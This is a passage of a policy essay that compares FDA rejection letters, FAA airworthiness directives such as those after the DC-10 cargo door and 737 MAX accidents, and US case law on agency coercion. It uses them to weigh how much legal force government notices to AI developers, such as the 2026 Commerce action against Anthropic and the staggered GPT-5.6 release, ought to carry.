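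A company could fairly leave a dozen minor points about laboratory methods out of a short press release, so a low match rate isn't damning in itself. But some of the omissions were much more serious. In 32 letters FDA called for a new clinical trial, which can delay a drug for years, and companies left this out about 40% of the time. In seven letters FDA noted a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one press release mentioned it, according to AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge* (2015).

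Companies disclosed even less about *refuse-to-file* letters, in which FDA declines to review an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 letters and 5% of the reasons in them.

These studies are a reason for caution about the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 of their work with government testers. The testers' reports are private, so outsiders can't check the accounts against them the way Lurie and colleagues checked drug companies' press releases against the FDA's letters.

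### Publishing the letters

On July 10, 2025, FDA published more than 200 complete response letters and cited the Lurie study as a reason. FDA said that companies "often misrepresent" why it turned them down. That claim goes beyond the study's figures, which measure what companies left out. The letters were all about drugs that FDA had since approved, and most were already public (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*).

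FDA made a larger change on September 4, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. It would remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information but leave in the company's name. FDA argued that other developers could learn from the mistakes and that investors would get complete information.

FDA had been deciding by itself what to remove from each rejection letter and when to post it, according to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update*. An unnamed drug company called this practice unlawful in a citizen petition dated April 20, 2026. It asked FDA to notify companies before publishing their letters, give them 10 days to object, and explain in writing any decision to publish over an objection, BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters* reports. The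 request for notice seems reasonable whether or not publication is lawful. A company knows best which details a competitor could use, and 10 days is a short delay when a letter might otherwise reveal a manufacturing secret.

FDA stopped posting new letters that month. A government spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency had "temporarily paused" the policy while it evaluated the process (*FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*). FDA later released 14 more letters (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*). It also planned a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, which would let it publish letters about unapproved drugs (RAPS, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). In October the agency repeated its commitment to openness about its decisions (FDA, 2026, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger*). By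 November 12 the disclosures appeared to be on hold again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

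## How aviation airworthiness directives work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an *airworthiness directive* when it finds a type of aircraft unsafe. Directives are legally enforceable rules, and anyone who flies an aircraft without complying breaks the law again on every flight. An airline that disagrees with a directive therefore can't ignore it and argue its case if the agency sues, as a company can with an FDA warning letter.

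### An unsafe condition in a shared design

eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, the government's online text of the rules, sets out a test with two parts. The FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in a product, meaning an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. It must also find that other products "of the same type design" probably have the same problem or will come to have it. A *type design* is the approved specification from which a manufacturer builds every aircraft of a given model.

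The second part separates design faults from faults in a single aircraft. If a mechanic fits a sensor badly, only that aircraft needs a repair. But if the software on every aircraft relies on a single sensor, a fault that has appeared in one can appear in any of them, and the FAA can act without finding it in each. The agency doesn't have to show that the manufacturer broke a rule, so it can issue a directive about a design that met every requirement.

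According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the manufacturer that holds the design approval must report defects, develop a correction and build it into new aircraft. Airlines and other owners and operators must make sure the aircraft they already fly comply with the directive.

### The parts of a directive

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA sent an emergency directive to American owners and operators on November 7. The version it published in December, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), illustrates what a directive contains.

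The *applicability* section covers all 737-8 and 737-9 aircraft. The *unsafe condition* section describes a chain of events: one sensor sends a value that is too high, the flight control system repeatedly lowers the nose, the crew has difficulty controlling the aircraft, and the aircraft may hit the ground. The *required action* is to revise the flight manual, and the *compliance time* is three days. Under *alternative methods of compliance*, the manager of an FAA office in Seattle can approve a different solution.

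The FAA also estimated that the work would cost $3,825 in all, at one hour and $85 for each of 45 American aircraft. It gave the name and phone number of an engineer who could answer questions, and it called the directive an interim measure. It cited an analysis by the manufacturer but gave no figures from it, and it didn't estimate how likely another accident was.

Under Part 39, anyone may propose an alternative method of complying with a directive, or a later deadline, if it provides an acceptable level of safety. The proposal must list specific actions, and nobody may use the alternative until the manager approves it. The office can tell other operators which methods it has approved. If a directive keeps an aircraft out of service, the owner can often get permission to fly it to a workshop for the repair.

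A directive still applies after an owner modifies the aircraft. If the modification interferes with the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another method. The request should propose specific actions to address the danger, unless the owner can show that the modification removed it.

### Standard, urgent and emergency directives

Under the standard process, the FAA publishes a proposed directive, collects public comments, and issues a final rule that responds to the substantive comments and may differ from the proposal (FAA, *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, 2024). For example, the FAA published one proposal on November 17, 2025, accepted comments until January 2, 2026, and received three (FAA, 2025).

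If operators have to finish the repair within 60 days, the FAA can adopt the rule at once and invite comments afterward. For a danger that needs immediate action, it issues an emergency directive. It can also do both, as it did for the 737 MAX. It took comments until January 22, 2019, more than two months after U.S. airlines had to change their manuals. Comments could still lead the FAA to correct the rule, but they couldn't delay it.

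When the FAA has a safety concern but has not found an unsafe condition that justifies a directive, it can publish an advisory information bulletin that alerts owners to the concern and recommends what to do about it. Manufacturers issue their own service bulletins, with instructions for inspecting or modifying an aircraft. The FAA can make a service bulletin binding by incorporating it in a directive. If the two conflict, the operator must follow the directive.

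### The DC-10 cargo door

On June 12, 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. As air rushed out of the hold, part of the cabin floor above it collapsed. Control cables ran beneath that floor, so a worse collapse could have left the pilots unable to steer. They landed in Detroit and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* attributed the accident to latches that had not engaged properly before the flight. The latch design allowed the door to look closed anyway.

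The FAA's western regional office began to prepare a directive. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the head of the FAA then spoke to the president of the McDonnell Douglas division that made the DC-10, and they agreed that a directive was unnecessary. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* identifies the two men as John Shaffer and Jackson McGowen, and reports that the company would issue service bulletins and treat them as mandatory itself. Pilotfriend adds that McGowen worried about a directive's effect on sales. These are popular retellings, and McGowen's motive is less certain than the fact that the FAA issued no directive.

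On March 3, 1974, the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 came open soon after takeoff from Paris. The aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. Pilotfriend reports that nobody had finished a modification to stiffen part of the door's linkage. McDonnell Douglas had issued the bulletin for that modification six months before it delivered the aircraft.

The FAA then made repairs compulsory. One directive covered every DC-10, and the agency had amended it four times by December 1975 (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes*, 1975). Another incorporated several of the manufacturer's service bulletins, which made them legally binding (FAA, 1974).

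The 1972 agreement was weak because it depended on one company's promise. A directive would have set a date after which no American airline could legally fly an unmodified DC-10, and regulators in other countries could have copied it. The directive would also have shown airlines, on the public record, that the FAA considered the door unsafe.

Even so, a directive might not have saved the Turkish aircraft. McDonnell Douglas still had the aircraft for six months after issuing the bulletin, so it did not need the airline to make the modification. A worker can skip a step whether it comes from a service bulletin or a directive, although a directive gives inspectors a stronger reason to check the work.

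The FAA had enough evidence to justify a directive after the Windsor accident. A door had come off in flight, investigators had worked out why, and every DC-10 had the same kind of latch. The FAA didn't need the memo that Dan Applegate, an engineering director at the subcontractor Convair, wrote fifteen days after the accident, predicting that other DC-10 doors would open in flight. In hindsight, people also give too much weight to warnings that came true, because regulators receive many warnings and few people remember the ones about accidents that never happened.

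### What the 737 MAX directive left out

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA quickly issued a legally binding directive, but its content was poor. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail), had pushed the plane's nose down. In 2016 Boeing had asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA had agreed, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Most 737 MAX pilots therefore didn't know it existed.

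The emergency version of the directive, FAA (2018), required pilots to follow an existing checklist for a "runaway stabilizer" if the stabilizer moved without their command and they noticed any of nine other signs, such as a shaking control column. The directive did not mention MCAS.

A draft of the directive named MCAS, but the FAA removed the name. In written answers that the House Transportation Committee (2020) published, the FAA said it did this because the investigation was at an early stage and a name that wasn't in the manuals could confuse pilots in an emergency. The agency wanted crews to recognize a runaway stabilizer and respond to it without trying to troubleshoot MCAS.

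This argument is reasonable about what pilots should do in the first few seconds, but weaker about what they should know before takeoff. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive left pilots with a poor understanding of how MCAS behaved. She added that an MCAS failure took longer to diagnose because its signs were quite different from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. For example, MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot stopped the movement with a switch, and the directive didn't require any training on this.

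The directive's failure to name MCAS can't fully explain the second crash. Boeing described the system in a message to its 737 customers on November 10, three days after the directive, so airlines had the information four months before that crash. The FAA and Boeing probably made a more serious mistake in relying on pilots to recover in time. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency about the test.

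The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to check what Boeing told it. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that the agency's engineers didn't fully understand the system until after the Lion Air crash. They began asking Boeing detailed questions about it at meetings in January 2019, two months after the FAA issued the directive.

### A forecast of 15 more crashes

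Meanwhile, the FAA had tried to work out how dangerous the aircraft was. Its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), combines estimates such as how often a fault will occur and how often the crew will fail to recover. The result is an expected number of crashes across a whole fleet.

The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA's assessment forecast 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the 737 MAX fleet. The House committee adds that this forecast assumed the directive was in force but MCAS was not repaired. The forecast also assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a life of about 30 years, and one pilot in 100 failing to respond properly.

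FlightGlobal dates the emergency directive to November 7 and this analysis to December 3, and the FAA also puts the directive first, so the directive couldn't have included the forecast. The Columbian, however, describes the directive as a result of the analysis. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, which the agency expected by July 2019.

The House committee translated the forecast of 15.4 crashes into one fatal crash every two years. That is an average over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and only 387 were in service by March 2019. If each of the 4,800 flies for 30 years, 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft would fly roughly 270 aircraft-years in the eight months until July. By this rough calculation, the forecast implied about a 3% chance of another crash before the repair.

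The officials who kept the fleet flying accepted a 3% chance of losing an airliner full of people, not the 15 crashes that a summary of the forecast can suggest. That risk is still alarming, and many regulators would have grounded the fleet.

The forecast was probably much too low. Its assumptions implied only about a 1% chance of a crash in the four months after the directive, yet one happened. That could have been bad luck, but a wrong input is more likely. If the forecast had assumed that one pilot in 10 would fail to recover, it would have predicted about 150 crashes over the life of the fleet and roughly a 25% chance of one before July.

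Inputs like this often came from someone's judgment. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that for a different analysis he needed the probability that pilots would respond wrongly to a failure. Several FAA pilots gave him widely varying estimates, and he settled on 1 in 100. A spokesman quoted in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* defended such analyses, saying they tend to overstate risk, partly because they take the most conservative approach. But the assumption about pilots was not conservative, given what had happened in Boeing's simulator.

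Congress ordered an outside review of the FAA's method for assessing risk in transport airplanes. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance used only single estimates of risk and didn't explain how uncertainty should affect a decision. It recommended comparing the whole range of plausible risk with the agency's limit. If the range spans the limit, officials can collect more data or give more weight to other protections, such as backup systems. It also found no documented process for independent experts to check the results. The FAA declined to discuss its 737 MAX analysis with the reviewers.

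According to The Columbian, the FAA must issue at least a directive when the forecast for a fleet exceeds 0.02 crashes. The forecast for the 737 MAX was 15.4, hundreds of times higher, so the plane needed a directive even though the forecast was uncertain. The uncertainty did matter for the harder decision of whether revised instructions would protect passengers until Boeing finished the software.

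### The second crash

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries grounded the model within two days. On the evening of March 12 the FAA said its data gave it no basis to do the same.

The next morning Boeing showed officials that the two aircraft had followed similar flight paths, and reported that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS can activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. It used an emergency order, which is a different legal instrument from a directive, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

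The foreign regulators acted on less evidence, and they would have looked hasty if the Ethiopian aircraft had crashed for an unrelated reason. But two similar crashes of a new model within five months were already strong grounds for suspicion, and the FAA also had its own forecast. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overridden its staff's recommendations. The inspector general told the FAA to document how it makes such decisions, according to HSToday.

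The "interim" directive of 2018 remained in force for two years. In November 2020, the FAA replaced it with a directive that required new flight control software, new crew procedures, wiring changes and a sensor test (FAA, 2020).

### Applying the test to AI models

In one respect, an AI model fits the phrase "same type design" better than an aircraft does, because every copy of a model's weights is identical, while two aircraft of the same type differ in wear and repairs. If one copy can write a working exploit, so can the rest, though the safeguards around them may differ. A finding about capabilities would have applied to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a finding that one of Fable's filters had failed didn't automatically apply to Mythos.

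Developers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name. The aviation rule for modified aircraft would work well here. A notice about one version would still apply to later ones until the developer showed that an update had removed the danger. The developer could usually show this by repeating the government's test, if the government had provided enough detail. For small updates, a short automatic test should be enough, since a full review of every change would delay fixes.

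The rule would work less well for a distilled model, which a developer trains on another model's answers. Such a model may have picked up a dangerous skill without the safeguards, but it has different weights and often a different owner, so calling it the same design would be a guess. The government could instead run the same tasks on any model it suspects and send a notice about each model that succeeds. It could do the same for a jailbreak that works on several developers' models. There is a partial precedent in aviation, where the FAA can issue a directive about an engine that several types of aircraft use.

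The lack of an agreed safety test for AI models is a bigger obstacle. The FAA approves a design before airlines carry passengers in it, and can compare a forecast of crashes with a numerical limit. Governments have no such approval process or limit for AI models. A legislature could copy the words "unsafe condition" into an AI law, but officials and developers would still disagree about whether a narrow jailbreak counts as one.

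Agreed tests would not settle everything either. In February 2019, between the two 737 MAX crashes, a draft FAA review found that MCAS complied with the regulations. The agency's Seattle office also considers questions that need no forecast, such as whether a single failure could cause a catastrophe. AI testers could already ask whether only one filter keeps users from a dangerous capability.

Airworthiness directives also depend on airlines and other operators wanting to avoid accidents. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to attack a hospital wants the dangerous capability, so a directive to users would not stop that person. The approach is better suited to a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer is then both manufacturer and operator.

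A government could copy some features of airworthiness directives even without an agreed safety test. It could name an official who can approve a different remedy. In June 2026 Anthropic might have offered to block all exploit writing while it repaired the filter, but the letter, as reported, explained only how to apply for an export license. The government could also have exempted the foreign engineers Anthropic needed for the repair, much as a plane can be allowed to fly to the workshop, and this would have helped.

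## How much force a notice to an AI developer should carry

A government can send an AI developer an order, like an airworthiness directive, or official advice, like an FDA warning letter. Officials can also pressure the developer without giving an order.

### Five degrees of force

| Degree | What the recipient must do by law | What follows if it declines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Nothing | Nothing | A test score with no advice attached |
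| Recommendation | Nothing | Nothing from the sender | The UK institute's reports to OpenAI in 2025 |
| Recommendation with a duty to answer | Reply, and give reasons for any refusal | Nothing, as long as it replied | US accident investigators' advice to the Transportation Secretary |
| Request backed by a threat | Nothing | Officials use some power they hold against it | A state commission's letters to a book distributor |
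| Order | Comply | A penalty for disobeying | The Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026 |

Only an order is fully binding. A recipient with a duty to answer must reply, but can still refuse the advice.

A developer may feel it has no choice but to comply with a request backed by a threat, even though the request is legally only advice. This can be worse for the developer than an order, because an order has to cite a law, and the developer can check whether that law applies. If officials only hint at consequences, there may be nothing on paper to check or appeal.

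A document's title is a poor guide to its force. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. The request is binding, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that doesn't comply.

### When a court treats advice as an order

American courts generally review only an agency's final actions, which is why the ear candle companies lost their case against FDA. The test for finality comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which the Supreme Court considered whether an agency's "opinion" could be a final action.

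The federal Bureau of Reclamation runs the Klamath Project, a system of lakes, dams and canals in Oregon and California. In 1992 it told the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might affect two endangered species of fish. The Service replied in a "biological opinion" that the project was likely to jeopardize the fish, and suggested keeping the water in two reservoirs above a minimum level. The Bureau agreed, and ranchers and irrigation districts that stood to lose water sued the Service.

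The Court held unanimously that the opinion was final. The Service had finished deciding, and the opinion had legal consequences because the Bureau could now lawfully harm some of the fish, but only if it kept to the conditions.

Later cases applied the same two conditions. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), an EPA order easily met both because it required a couple to restore their land according to an approved plan and to let officials in. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court let a company challenge a finding that its land contained federally protected waters. The finding didn't order the company to do anything, but the opposite finding would have protected it from federal enforcement for five years, so the company had lost something of legal value.

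A CAISI report that recommends a better filter would fail the second condition, because the developer has the same legal rights before and after it arrives. The NSA's designation of a model as "covered" is a closer case because it looks like a finished decision, but it has no legal consequences while the framework is voluntary. If Congress later required a license for covered models, or protected developers from lawsuits when they followed the government's advice, the designation would start to resemble the finding in *Hawkes*.

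A binding notice isn't always open to review. The June letter immediately imposed a legal duty on Anthropic, but Congress has exempted export controls from most review of this kind.

### When advice is really a threat

A separate line of cases deals with officials who avoid giving orders. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission sent a distributor lists of publications it considered bad for young people. In its notices, the commission mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, said the police had the lists too, and added that cooperation would remove the need for a referral. A police officer then visited to see what the distributor had done. The commission had no power to punish anyone and said it was only advising booksellers of their rights, but the Supreme Court found that the distributor had not complied voluntarily.

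The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had found real violations in insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members. According to the NRA, she privately told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent insurers "guidance letters" encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA. An appeals court saw nothing wrong with the letters, partly because their tone was even-handed and unthreatening.

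The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously. It read the letters together with the meeting, and held that an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to punish them. The test is whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse action. Lower courts look at four things, none of them decisive alone:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
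- whether the official has power over the recipient;
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat;
- whether the message mentioned bad consequences.

Because Vullo had asked for an early dismissal, the Court assumed that the NRA's allegations were true and did not decide what had happened. It also left open whether Vullo was immune from paying damages.

These cases forbid officials to use threats to punish or suppress views. They would apply fairly directly if an official pressed a developer to stop its model from criticizing the president. A request to block working exploits is much less like censorship, and a developer that sued over such a request might well lose. The four factors are still a good way to tell advice from pressure, whether or not the pressure is illegal.

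The Court's reasoning implies that the same sentence has different force depending on who signs it. The Court compared a strongly worded letter from a federal prosecutor with one from a distant school board. "We recommend that you delay this release" is plain advice when it comes from the UK institute, which can't punish anyone. It would carry more force coming from the Commerce Secretary, who controls export licenses. CAISI is in an awkward position because it has no such powers but belongs to the Secretary's department.

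The kind of threat matters too. When the FDA mentions seizures and injunctions in a warning letter, it is citing penalties that the law provides for the violation in the letter, and the company can contest them in court. Suppose instead that an official offered to drop an inquiry into a developer's chip purchases if the developer delayed a model. The developer would be delaying the model to escape an unrelated problem, and a court would never examine whether the model was dangerous.

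### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24. A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

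On June 26 OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release but had not expected limits this severe. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was limiting access at the government's request and didn't want this to become "the long-term default".

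After CAISI did more testing, OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted."

The case is mixed on the four factors. The text of the request is not public, so outsiders can't judge its tone, and there are no reports that officials mentioned consequences. The two offices that made the request don't regulate AI companies. But Lutnick has power over them, and he had used it against Anthropic 12 days before he spoke to Altman. OpenAI's reaction also suggests pressure, since it accepted terms that it publicly said it disliked.

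*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the Anthropic controls implicitly threatened every other developer. The center is a Democratic-leaning think tank and a fierce critic of President Trump, but the inference is reasonable, because any company in OpenAI's position would have asked its lawyers what happened to Anthropic.

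Some evidence supports the other side. OpenAI describes its cooperation as voluntary, and it was already working with officials on the release when Anthropic withdrew its models. It may have decided that good relations were worth two weeks of limited access. It also had less to lose than Anthropic, because no customers were using its model yet.

A sensible company would probably have understood this request as backed by export controls, even if nobody in government intended that. The export bureau chief's "tools at our disposal" remark to Congress made the link clearer, but it came after OpenAI's launch and can't have influenced its decision.

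The White House official also overstated the June executive order's effect by saying that it rules out mandatory licensing. The text in the Federal Register does not authorize licensing, but it doesn't forbid licensing under another law. It also preserves the powers agencies already had, such as the one Commerce used against Anthropic.

Officials who mean only to advise can reduce the ambiguity by putting the limits of the request in writing. The sentence "no such permission is required" would have been far more useful to OpenAI in June than in July. OpenAI might not have believed it after the Anthropic letter, but the company would have had a document to show a court if Commerce had then imposed controls.

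### A duty to answer

Governments have a middle course, which they use in other fields, between advice that a developer can quietly ignore and an order that it has to obey.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. Under federal law (49 U.S.C. § 1135), the Transportation Secretary, whose department includes the FAA, must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The answer must include a timetable for any part the Secretary accepts and detailed reasons for refusing any part. The board publishes both the recommendation and the answer. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also report to Congress every year on unfinished work and refusals, and explain any missed deadlines.

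The Department of Transportation's own rules, *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026), shorten the limit to 30 days for urgent recommendations and call for regular updates on those still open.

The duty to give written reasons for a refusal dates from a law of January 1975, ten months after the Turkish Airlines DC-10 crashed near Paris. Had the law existed when the first cargo door failed, it would not have forced the FAA to issue a directive. But the FAA would have found it harder to refuse in writing, with reasons, than to rely on the private agreement between its head and the manufacturer.

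This duty binds a government department, but coroners in England and Wales can impose a similar one on private companies. When an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner sends a report to whoever could reduce it, such as a hospital or a manufacturer. The recipient has 56 days to describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why it will do nothing. The coroner can't tell the recipient what to do, and there is no specific penalty for not replying.

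The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt about 80% of its recommendations, though many of them have no duty to answer. Researchers at King's College London found published replies to only about 38% of coroners' reports on deaths in pregnancy and soon after birth. The first figure measures adoption and the second measures replies, so comparing them doesn't show which system works better. Some replies to coroners may also have gone unpublished. Still, a legal duty to reply doesn't guarantee a reply if nobody follows up. The Chief Coroner has since begun to publish a list of those who fail to respond.

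A law could require an AI developer to answer each serious finding by a fixed date. The developer would either accept the finding and say what it will do and when, or explain why it refuses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests something similar for outside evaluators who work inside a company. The developer would publish which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible and when they will finish, and then post progress updates. The paper also warns that under voluntary versions, evaluators may have to accept an exit clause that lets the developer block publication. If the developer uses the clause, the public learns only that a review took place.

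Answering a notice takes a developer a few days of staff time, and the government can require an answer without being right about the danger. If the testers have made a mistake, the developer can explain it in its answer. If the developer has no good reason for refusing to act, it has to either act or put a bad reason on record.

A requirement to reply to a notice does little in an emergency, and a company could technically comply with vague answers. The government can reduce this vagueness by asking specific questions. "Does the jailbreak still work on the current version?" is harder to evade than "What steps have you taken?"

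### What developers did about 179 significant findings

The best evidence that AI developers need such a duty is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

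Most of these did not allege danger. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, were based on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible safety hazard under developers' own published policies. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then searched for a public response from the company to each one.

The paper found no specific and proportionate company response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Some government policy response followed 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

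The study doesn't establish that developers ignore 86% of serious warnings. The 154 would include a company that repaired a safeguard the next day but told only the testers, and one that announced a new filter without crediting anyone. Developers have a good reason not to publicize some repairs, since describing them can help attackers look for remaining weaknesses. Other developers may have fixed the problem in their next model, or had good grounds to think the finding was wrong.

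The sample also leaves out private reports, such as those that led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards in 2025. If findings go unpublished because testers and companies are working well together, the published ones will make companies look less responsive than they are.

The study could also overstate the share of findings that companies dealt with, because it counts an announced measure as a response even if the measure doesn't work. If all 25 public responses were effective, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. If some failed, it could be lower than 14%.

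That range is too wide to show that governments need to give more orders. It is a good reason to require companies to reply to each finding, because the replies would show how many of the 154 they had dealt with. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after comparing AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have formal procedures for responses, repairs and follow-up.

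### What the law allows now

The EU has the most complete set of powers. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must give facts and reasons. It does not require the developer to do anything, but it can lead the Commission to demand documents or evaluate the model.

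If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on that scale, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. The power to make promises binding would have been useful in the DC-10 case. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to impose fines took effect on August 2, 2026.

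California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They usually have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The act gives no official the power to order a model offline because it is dangerous, so a notice under it would have to allege a breach, for example that a developer released a model without running a test it had promised in its framework.

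At the federal level, no statute written for AI gives an agency the power to order a dangerous model off the market, so Commerce had to use export law. Several proposals would change that:

- The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are both before Congress. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI supports the first.
- Anthropic had been circulating a bill that Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
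- In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

None of these appears to have become law by early December.

The word "imminent" would matter a great deal in the leaked bill because capability tests almost never show that harm is imminent. They measure what a model can do, not what anyone is planning. On the public evidence, the government could not have met that standard in June. Supporters could say the standard would have worked as intended, since a court would have protected Anthropic from a weak case. But it might also stop the government from acting on a strong finding about biological weapons until it had evidence of a plot.

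Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. From the opposite side, David Sacks dismissed Amodei's later plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies that helped write them. His complaint has some basis because, although Anthropic would be subject to its own proposals, large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than new ones.

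Leading developers have also discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who suggested a counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that supervises American brokers and can fine or expel them. A notice from such a body could carry as much force as a government order for any developer that had to belong to it.

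Critics of the current American arrangement disagree about whether it is too strong or too weak. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who calls it an informal licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on the state. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues for much more force. It argues that many experts expect the worst dangers to arise while companies develop AI, before any release. An order to withdraw a product would come too late for those dangers, which is a reason to take Amodei's power over training seriously.

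The Center for American Progress takes a middle position. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and even that the June controls may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a clear temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a statute could strengthen the government's powers while making its decisions easier to challenge. Officials would no longer need to rely on export law, and developers would know which rules officials had to follow.

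### Advice or orders

People who favor advisory notices usually assume that developers want to fix real dangers. This is true of most faults that are cheap to repair. OpenAI closed the holes in ChatGPT Agent within a day without being threatened. It is much less certain when the remedy is to withdraw a profitable product. Many of the tobacco retailers that FDA warned failed to do so. A frontier developer has more to lose from a scandal than a small e-cigarette shop does, but it also has far more revenue at stake.

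They also argue that the developer knows its model better than the government does, which is true of the safeguards but not of how the model compares with unreleased rivals. The company that knows the most about a danger may also have the strongest motive to play it down. An advisory notice lets the better-informed party decide, which is sensible only if that party also bears most of the harm.

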